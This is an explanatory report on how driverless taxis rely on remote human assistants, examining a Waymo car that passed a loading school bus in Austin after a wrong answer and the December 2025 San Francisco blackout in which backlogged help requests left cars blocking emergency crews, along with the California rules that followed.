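A driverless taxi gets stuck in many of the same places as a delivery robot, but it weighs about two tonnes and travels at the speed of traffic, so a helper's mistake can do much more harm. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a question to a remote helper. The helper gave the wrong answer, and the taxi followed it and drove past the bus, although companies that run driverless cars say the cars can reject bad advice.

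### From the car's question to its next move

A driverless car asks for help when its software can't proceed or is unsure how to, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which draws on letters from seven companies. The helper, usually called a remote assistant, may be in another state or country.

According to Waymo's 2024 description of its service, the remote assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and can rewind it to see what happened before the car requested help. Besides answering yes-or-no questions, the assistant can tell the car which lane to use or propose a path around an obstacle, and the car then does the driving.

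Several companies told the senator that if a car can't reach an assistant in time, it falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over. This works only if the car can pull over without help.

Assistants also deal with accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a schoolchild, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Waymo has a specially trained team in the United States for collisions, towing and dealing with the police.

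California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, as the engineers do. Giving a car a new goal or telling it to fall back to a safe state counts as assistance (California Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

Nearly every company told the senator that its staff don't drive the cars, but Tesla said its operators can take control and drive at up to 10 mph. A low limit makes sense because a remote driver sees the road with a slight delay. Suppose the pictures take 0.3 seconds to arrive, the driver takes a second to react, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the car. The car would travel about 7 metres before it began to brake at 10 mph, and about 21 metres at 30 mph.

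### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results on 31 March.

None of the seven companies would say how often their cars get help. The senator's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are, and that Tesla's refusal matters most because its operators can also drive the cars remotely.

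The public should know how many requests the cars make per mile, but that figure would be easy to misread. A car that asks about every school bus makes more requests than one that drives past them all, so ranking companies by requests per mile would favor the second car's company. The public would learn more from what the cars ask about, how long people take to answer, how often the answers are wrong and how often the cars reject them. Publishing this would reveal little about how the software works, and companies have to record most of it anyway to manage their staff.

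Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The senator's office objects that a foreign licence can't replace an American test because the rules of the road differ between countries. At the other companies, all assistants have a US licence except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability.

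The office also asked about delay, the time information takes to travel between car and assistant. The figures below are one-way, and dashes mark figures the senator's report leaves out.

| Company | Usual delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | – |
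| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The senator's office cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

For assistance, these differences are probably too small to matter much. Sending Waymo's pictures and returning the answer takes a total of 0.3 seconds with an assistant in the US and 0.5 seconds with one overseas. If the assistant takes five seconds to look and reply, the whole exchange takes 5.3 or 5.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 25 mph would travel 59 or 61 metres. Almost all of that distance is due to the assistant's response time, and the car covers none of it if it has stopped to ask.

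A connection that usually has a delay of 150 milliseconds may still freeze for several seconds on a crowded network, and a frozen picture of a quiet street looks much like a live one. An assistant needs to see how old the picture is, and the car needs to discard an answer based on an old one. Zoox told the senator that its cars won't act on guidance based on stale information if it "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

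All seven companies gave some version of this assurance. Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate".

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a school bus in Austin stopped at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. On a road like this, Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus.

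The order of events matters:

1. An empty Waymo car came the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed, in the lane beside the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

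Six vehicles in all passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB account doesn't explain why the assistant said no, or state how long the assistant took, what was on the screen or how old the picture was. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. *Remote Back Seat Operators* asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but gives no evidence on either point. The same report criticises overseas staffing, which can't explain this error because the assistant was in the United States.

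School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB calls its account preliminary and is still determining the probable cause. That cause could include the wording of the prompt, the picture, the assistant's training, or software that let a single "No" decide the outcome. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and adds in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that any recommendations will not be binding.

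### Earlier and later cases

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months by then, apparently for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, traces a series of cases to an August 2025 software release. The cars were designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

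Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The notice doesn't mention remote assistants.

The January case came after the update. The car stopped and asked for help, as a cautious car should, and moved only after it got an answer. So a software fix can work as intended and still leave the person who answers as a weak point. This is only one reading of one case, and it may not fit the others.

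The NTSB is also investigating an Austin case from 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and later added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. It isn't clear how many of these incidents involved a question to a remote assistant.

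Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and someone has to notice a violation before a car can be cited. Koopman points out that Austin's cases came to light mainly because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, people had to see the violations as they happened.

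### When a car should disbelieve its helper

A car can reject bad advice most easily when the advice conflicts with something it can measure. If an assistant proposes a path through a parked lorry, the car detects the lorry and stays put. The companies' assurance is believable for advice of that kind.

A question of fact is different, because the car asks it when its own sensors haven't settled the matter. To reject the answer, it has to give some weight to what it believed before it asked. Bayes' rule shows how much:

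odds after "No" = odds before × P("No" if the signals are active) / P("No" if they are not)

Suppose that an assistant is right 95% of the time, whatever the true answer is. A "No" then divides the odds of an active school bus by 19 (0.95 / 0.05). With an assistant who is right 99% of the time, it divides them by 99. In this invented example, the chance that the bus is still loading depends heavily on how sure the car was to begin with:

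| Car's estimate before asking | After "No" from a 95% assistant | After "No" from a 99% assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% |
| 99% | 84% | 50% |

If passing a loading bus is 50 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should drive on only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1/51, or about 2%. If the car's estimate of that chance was 90% before it asked, it should stay where it is after a "No", even from the better assistant. If its estimate was only 50%, it can drive on after a "No" from the better assistant but not from the other one.

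The public doesn't know how much confidence the Austin car's software assigned to its own reading of the scene, or whether it weighs answers in this way. It may have rated an active school bus as unlikely, which would have left little basis for rejecting the answer. Or it may have had good evidence of flashing lights and stop arms, which the "No" then overrode. In either case, the car's ability to reject advice did not protect against a wrong answer to a question it had sent.

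One remedy is to ask a second person whenever the first says it's safe to pass a possible school bus. If two independent assistants who are each right 95% of the time both say so, the odds that it is a school bus fall by a factor of 361, which lowers a car's estimate from 50% to 0.3%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture are not independent, and the second opinion takes somebody else's time. The car could also wait, because a school bus normally pulls in its stop arms and leaves within a minute or two, and the car then no longer needs help.

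If the car does drive on, it can still detect people and brake. Waymo said in its recall notice that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars passed school buses. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the car in Santa Monica braked and still hit the child. The law makes drivers stop for school buses because a child can step out too late for anyone to brake in time.

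### Starting from nothing

Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they see a new scene with each request. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people can take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, people placed the cars they had seen on a map of the road and estimated the cars' relative speeds.

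People placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. An assistant who replies within two or three seconds may therefore know roughly what is on the road but have a poor idea of how fast it is moving.

The Austin question was easier in one way, because it directed the assistant to a single object. But flashing lights are hard to judge at a glance, because a picture can catch them between flashes. The stop arms would have been a more reliable clue if the assistant could see them. Adding a few seconds of recorded video to the prompt might help, as might highlighting the bus, though the answer would be slightly slower.

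Faster networks can't do much about this. If people need seven seconds to take in a scene, cutting the delay by a tenth of a second makes almost no difference, but rewarding assistants for quick replies could do real harm.

### Long quiet periods and rare events

Remote assistants may go long periods with few requests, then get one that needs their full attention. The studies of drone operators and partly automated driving described earlier found that people get worse at monitoring over time.

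The people in those studies had to notice events for themselves. A remote assistant gets an alert, which should prevent the simplest lapse, not looking at all. An alert helps less when the assistant has just answered forty easy questions and expects the next one to be easy too.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how such expectations affect people. Participants searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff check luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

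Suppose software sends assistants 1,000 pictures of possible school buses. If 500 show a loading bus and the assistants miss 7% of them, the cars get 35 wrong answers. If only 10 show a loading bus and the assistants miss 30%, the cars get three wrong answers. The second set produces fewer mistakes, but each child at a bus stop is much less protected. Cars that request help with every yellow van could therefore make assistants worse at recognising real school buses, because those buses would be a smaller share of the pictures they see.

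The comparison is loose, because searching a cluttered picture is harder than answering a question about one vehicle, but companies could test it on their own staff. Airport security software inserts fake threats into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often, and a taxi company could likewise mix recordings of school buses into its assistants' work. The company would also learn how often each assistant is wrong, and the car needs this error rate to apply Bayes' rule. The test questions would take up assistants' time, so the company would have to send them when few real cars were waiting.

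### Leading questions

A prompt can also influence the answer by suggesting one, and medicine provides strong evidence of this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

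Radiologists have years of training and usually more time than a remote assistant. If a wrong suggestion can affect them this much, a prompt such as "is this lane closed?" could probably lead an assistant to agree with a car that has misread a row of cones.

But this is a poor explanation for Austin. If the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" suggests either answer, it suggests yes, and the assistant said no. Four vehicles had driven past the bus before the assistant answered, which might have suggested no, but nobody has reported whether the assistant saw them.

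The wording could also have caused trouble because the question has two parts. An assistant might answer "No" because the vehicle isn't a school bus, because its signals are off, or because the picture doesn't show whether they are on. The car receives the same answer in all three cases. Two separate questions, or a third answer such as "I can't tell", would distinguish these cases and give the car a reason to stay put when the assistant is unsure. KnowNo's multiple-choice questions include "an option not listed here" for a similar reason.

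### Licences, locations and the rules since March

California has done the most since March 2026 to regulate remote assistants for driverless cars. On 28 April, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require assistants to be trained and certified for their tasks. They must also be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. Companies must tell the department who their assistants are.

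Assistants also need a valid driving licence, but the department told the California Assembly Transportation Committee that a foreign one counts. Waymo can therefore keep its staff in the Philippines.

The rules barely cover fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles, like other lorry drivers, may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The committee notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles, including taxis, have no such limit, and it mentions none for assistants. This gap is strange given what researchers have found about long watching tasks, though an assistant who answers a few requests an hour may tire differently from a driver.

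California's legislature later passed SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September. An earlier version would have required remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence, with at least one of them for every three cars, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on both jobs although the tasks are vastly different.

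The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), applies the location and licence rules only to remote drivers. In its findings at the top of the law, the legislature says that people "providing remote input" must also be in the country because of longer delays overseas, but the binding sections don't require this.

The distinction between steering a car remotely and answering its questions is reasonable for delay, which affects somebody who is steering far more. It is less convincing for judgement. The assistant in Austin was not driving, but the car moved because of their one-word answer. Testing whether assistants can recognise a loading school bus in a camera image would address the risk of a wrong answer more directly than a rule about which country they work in.

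From July 2028, SB 1246 will also require companies to have enough staff and network capacity for assistants to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars off. That should shorten the wait for a person. An assistant still needs, above all, a few seconds to look before answering, so it would be a mistake to read the requirement as a demand for instant answers.

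### What companies still don't have to disclose

California no longer requires companies to report disengagements, in which a car's automated mode shuts off because of a failure or a safety problem. They must instead report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive it away, in person or remotely. A stop doesn't count as an immobilization if the car gets an answer from a remote worker and then drives on by itself.

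The Austin case would therefore not have appeared in these reports if it had happened in California, because the car never became immobilized and there was no crash. A police officer who saw it could have issued a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the department within 72 hours. The notice has to include the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself, but it doesn't have to include whether a person had told the car that the way was clear.

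SB 1246 adds quarterly statistics, but they mostly cover emergencies, breakdowns and the technicians sent to stranded cars. Companies will still not have to publish how many questions their cars send to remote staff, or how many of the answers are wrong.

Senator Edward J. Markey has promised a federal bill that would cover these reports as well as the location, delay and qualifications of remote assistants. In March, his office also asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote assistants. A useful reporting rule would cover wrong answers that did no harm, like the one in Austin, because they are far more common than crashes and show what needs fixing before a child gets hurt. Only the companies can count these answers. The NTSB could reconstruct the Austin case in public only because the school bus had its own cameras and there was a record of the prompt and the reply.

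## The San Francisco blackout: too many requests at once

Three weeks before the assistant in Austin gave one car a wrong answer, so many Waymo cars requested help at once during a power cut in San Francisco that replies came late. The cars waited in the road for replies, and some of them blocked emergency crews.

### What happened on 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited until somebody replied.

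Most of the timeline comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) contains the company's answers to the commission's questions. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also represents the views of the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
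| 12:00 | The first signals go dark. Waymo sees no notable problems. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and replies slow down. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the recall. |
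| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars in the way. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly counts these stops as "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county's transport authority repeats the mistake. There were about half that many cars, and they averaged nearly two stops each.

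More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car 62 times.

It's hard to say how bad the 1,593 stops were. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and that nobody can tell without an expert review whether a car needed the help it got. But the total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. If every stop had lasted the two-minute minimum, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. The true figure is certainly higher, but Waymo treats the durations as confidential. The 96% figure also ignores duration, so a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off counts as a success.

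### Dispatchers on hold

When a Waymo car is in the way, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step takes a firefighter away from the emergency, and the last two also require a Waymo employee to be free.

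Between about 3 pm and 8 pm on 20 December, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The calls took up about half of one dispatcher's time over those five hours, on a day when emergency calls were about 40% above average. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

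The delays also affected patients and fire crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm came upon a stopped Waymo car. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

At 5:32, the city sent firefighters to another fire and told driverless-car companies to keep their cars out of the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire units anyway. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

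SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, once for 41 minutes. The agency thinks it missed many more incidents because its staff were too busy to write reports. It also concedes that the blackout itself caused much of the disruption, and that most of the extra emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

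In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising driverless cars, and that this public contribution deserves more recognition. A measure such as the expert proportion omits their help because it covers only the helpers a company employs.

### How seventy assistants run out

Waymo published its staffing figures two months after the blackout. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The company hasn't said how many were on duty during the blackout on 20 December.

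To see how a team of that size could fall behind, suppose that each answer takes 30 seconds and that a car normally asks for help once an hour. These two numbers are invented. So is the third, which is that cars in the blackout ask every three minutes:

| | Normal hour | Blackout hour |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the 829 cars in the area | 829 | 16,580 |
| Requests from the other 2,171 cars | 2,171 | 2,171 |
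| Assistants needed | 25 | 156 |

On a normal day, nearly two thirds of the 70 assistants would be idle. During the blackout, the company would have needed more than twice as many assistants as it had, even though almost three quarters of its cars were driving as usual.

The queue wouldn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Seventy people can give 140 answers a minute, so the wait W, in minutes, settles where

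829 / (3 + W) + 2,171 / (60 + W) = 140

This gives a wait of nearly five minutes for each answer. At any moment, about 510 of the 829 cars would be in the queue. If all cities share one queue, a car in Phoenix requesting help with a parked lorry would wait just as long.

The example shows how a backlog forms, but it's too extreme to be a reconstruction of the blackout. In it, the cars send 16,580 requests in an hour, but the real cars crossed only about 7,000 dark signals all day. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour and each had needed a 30-second answer, they would have kept 58 people busy. Requests from other cities would have raised the total to 76, barely more than the 70 on duty in February.

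So something else probably made the real backlog worse. Answers may have taken far longer than 30 seconds, since a crowded junction without lights is hard to judge from a camera image. The cars may have asked several times at the same junction, or asked about traffic jams as well as the lights. Or fewer assistants may have been available than in February. Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests per hour and the time each one took.

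### Why the average is misleading

If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour at unrelated moments, an average of 25 assistants are busy at a time. The number would exceed 40 about 0.2% of the time and 70 almost never. Someone planning from ordinary days would reasonably conclude that 70 assistants were plenty.

That conclusion holds only while the cars get stuck for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, every car in the area has the same reason to ask for help at the same time. The cars also run the same software, so a situation that makes one hesitate is likely to make the others hesitate too. Human drivers vary more at a junction where the traffic lights are out. Some wait too long and others push through, so traffic keeps moving, though not very safely.

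Sharing assistants between cities doesn't solve this, because in the example a single city needs more people than the whole company has on duty.

A car waiting for help can also block the car behind it, which may then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who take requests in order of arrival can spend their time on cars that can't move until the car ahead does. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and speculates that one made these delays worse. Waymo has since told the city that it created a kind of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

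### An outdated rule or bad management?

Waymo blames a cautious rule. The company says it set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

This is plausible, because in the same invented example, 50 cars asking every three minutes would keep only eight assistants busy. A small fleet could therefore ask about every dark signal, and the rule would have seemed to work until the blackout.

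Philip Koopman, the safety engineer quoted earlier on the school bus cases, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to be at fault, and he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

The two explanations are compatible. A rule in the software determines whether a car asks for help at a dark signal, but someone at the company has to check that the rule still makes sense when the fleet is many times larger. Waymo knew how many cars and assistants it had, so it could have done a calculation like the one above in a few minutes.

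Waymo's description of the blackout as a "novel challenge" is only partly convincing. Power cuts on this scale are rare, but San Francisco has planned for earthquakes for decades, and the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

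At a city hearing in March 2026, a supervisor asked whether it mattered that some of the assistants were in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said their location "had no implications" for the outage. Jain was probably right, since the extra delay from the distance is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

### Four ways to shorten the queue

In the example, Waymo could bring the demand down to what 70 assistants can handle in any of these ways:

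| Change made on its own | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Each car asks less often | every 3 minutes | every 8 minutes |
| More assistants | 70 | 156 |
| Fewer cars in the blackout area | 829 | 311 |
| Faster answers | 30 seconds | 13 seconds |

These are minimums, because a team that is busy every second still builds up a queue whenever requests bunch together.

Having assistants answer faster is the worst choice. They would need most of the 13 seconds just to take in the scene, so they would have almost no time to think and would give wrong answers instead of late ones.

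Asking less often looks like the best choice, if the cars can do it safely. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals there as part of the outage and send fewer requests about them. Because all the cars have the same problem, one person can answer for the whole neighbourhood if the question is whether the lights are really off.

But a car can't use that answer to determine whether a particular junction is clear. If the confirmation used to stop cars from pulling out in front of somebody, removing it will cause some crashes. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo hasn't said how many happened without help, or how often an assistant told a car to wait, which would show how useful the requests were. If assistants said "go" 999 times in 1,000, most of the requests were probably unnecessary.

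The right number of requests also depends on how busy the assistants are. When nobody is waiting, a question takes half a minute of an assistant's time and barely delays traffic, but with a five-minute queue, the car also blocks a lane for five minutes. An assistance policy with a fixed penalty for asking, like Ask4Help's, doesn't account for this. A policy could raise the penalty as the queue grows, but it would be dangerous if the car then crossed junctions it was unsure about because nobody was free. It would be better for the car to take a route with fewer dark signals, or to pull over before the junction and ask from there.

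Pulling over first would also improve the fallback state. Smith says a car that merely pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the engineering category for cars that can reach a safe state without human help.

Hiring extra staff is the most expensive remedy. To keep 86 more people at their desks around the clock, on 40-hour weeks, Waymo would have to employ about 360 more assistants, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Training other employees and calling them in when needed would be cheaper, but they would have to start within minutes and judge junctions they rarely see. Jain told the March hearing that Waymo can increase the number of assistants to match demand. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't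 say how many people it had added.

Waymo could also have withdrawn the fleet earlier. It was already recalling cars for its own reasons at 3 pm, about two hours before the backlog formed. An earlier withdrawal would have needed to clear the area while assistants were still answering promptly. By 5:55, the recall was probably adding to the problem, because cars returning to the depot also have to cross dark junctions. That may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended the service.

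Suspending service at noon would have been an overreaction. Only some signals were out, and the cars were handling them. People also needed the rides. One resident told Fortune about ordering an Uber to the airport because the train station had shut. But Waymo had no warning between noon and 5 pm that the requests would soon be more than its staff could handle. It has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Whether the alert helps will depend on how early it goes off and whether the person who sees it has the authority to stop taking bookings.

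This gets harder as the fleet grows. If Waymo doubled both its cars and its assistants, the ratio would still be one to 43, but the company would have to find 172 extra people in the example instead of 86. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis, reports that Koopman and the engineering professor Missy Cummings want robotaxi companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA likewise asks the state to require emergency plans that scale with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Such exercises would be a good way to check whether the extra assistants turn up.

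An earthquake could be worse, because it might take down the phone network along with the power. Then no number of assistants could reach the cars, and the outcome would depend only on what the cars did on their own.

### Thirty seconds to reach a person

A 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The law doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a remote assistant.

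Had Waymo met that standard during the blackout, dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total across the 31 calls, a large improvement. The standard also forces a company to keep some staff free to answer these calls when its own cars are sending many requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so a caller reporting a stuck ambulance could have had to wait while staff handled requests from cars, including the one blocking it.

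But getting through by phone doesn't always get the car moved. In the ambulance case, city staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 and were still trying to find out when help would come at 5:55. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car. State senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, said responders should have "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail" (*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

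SB 1246 tries to fill that gap. Until now, companies have had no duty to send anyone when their cars break down or block a road, as the cities' lobbyist Damon Conklin complains in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026). The new law lets local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay would probably have qualified for a fine, but 30 minutes is a very long time to block an ambulance.

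From July 2028, the law requires enough assistants to answer every request immediately, which could be much more demanding. Read literally, this would mean staffing for the worst hour of the year, or 156 people in the example. A company could also comply far more cheaply by making its cars ask for help less often. Regulators should therefore check how the cars behave when they don't ask for help, as well as how quickly people answer requests.

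### The Fourth of July

Three days after the deadline for the 30-second rule, Waymo cars jammed part of San Francisco again. Dozens got stuck in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show, and that stopped cars trapped the city's shuttle buses.

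The trouble came from crowds and traffic, so it doesn't show that the fixes for dark signals failed. The reports also don't say that Waymo's assistants had too many requests. A car with an empty battery needs a tow truck even if an assistant answers its request quickly.

It does show that a remedy for one shared problem may not help with the next. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars travel in a long line, and if the first doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". That can happen at a dark signal, in a crowd or beside a closed road. The fireworks were also scheduled, so Waymo could have limited the number of cars in the area beforehand without waiting for an alert.

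Waymo replied that its cars had coped well with other big events, including World Cup matches. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary to ask for standards that would make companies prove they are ready for large crowds before they deploy. He has little power to set such standards himself, because state agencies regulate the cars.

### What the state has done so far

The state has been slow to take up the blackout. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, the judge asked Waymo's lawyer whether the number of cars that had stopped was confidential, and the lawyer said yes (transcript, CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The company cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo released the figures voluntarily but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

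In February, San Francisco asked the commission to address disaster planning early in its review of the rules. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from 4 September, instead covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports and other administrative matters, and has no heading for stalled cars or emergency plans. The review is still open, so the commission may add them later. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the commission has meanwhile let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego.

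The state can act quickly. On 17 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), so the ban isn't a response to the blackout.

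The department has to publish only summary statistics from the quarterly data that SB 1246 requires, according to CalMatters' summary of the law. San Francisco wants to know how long each car stood still and where, so that it can see, for example, whether the same cars keep stopping outside a fire station. Waymo has given the commission detailed reports about what happened on 20 December, but the city still wasn't allowed to see them when it filed its comments in February.
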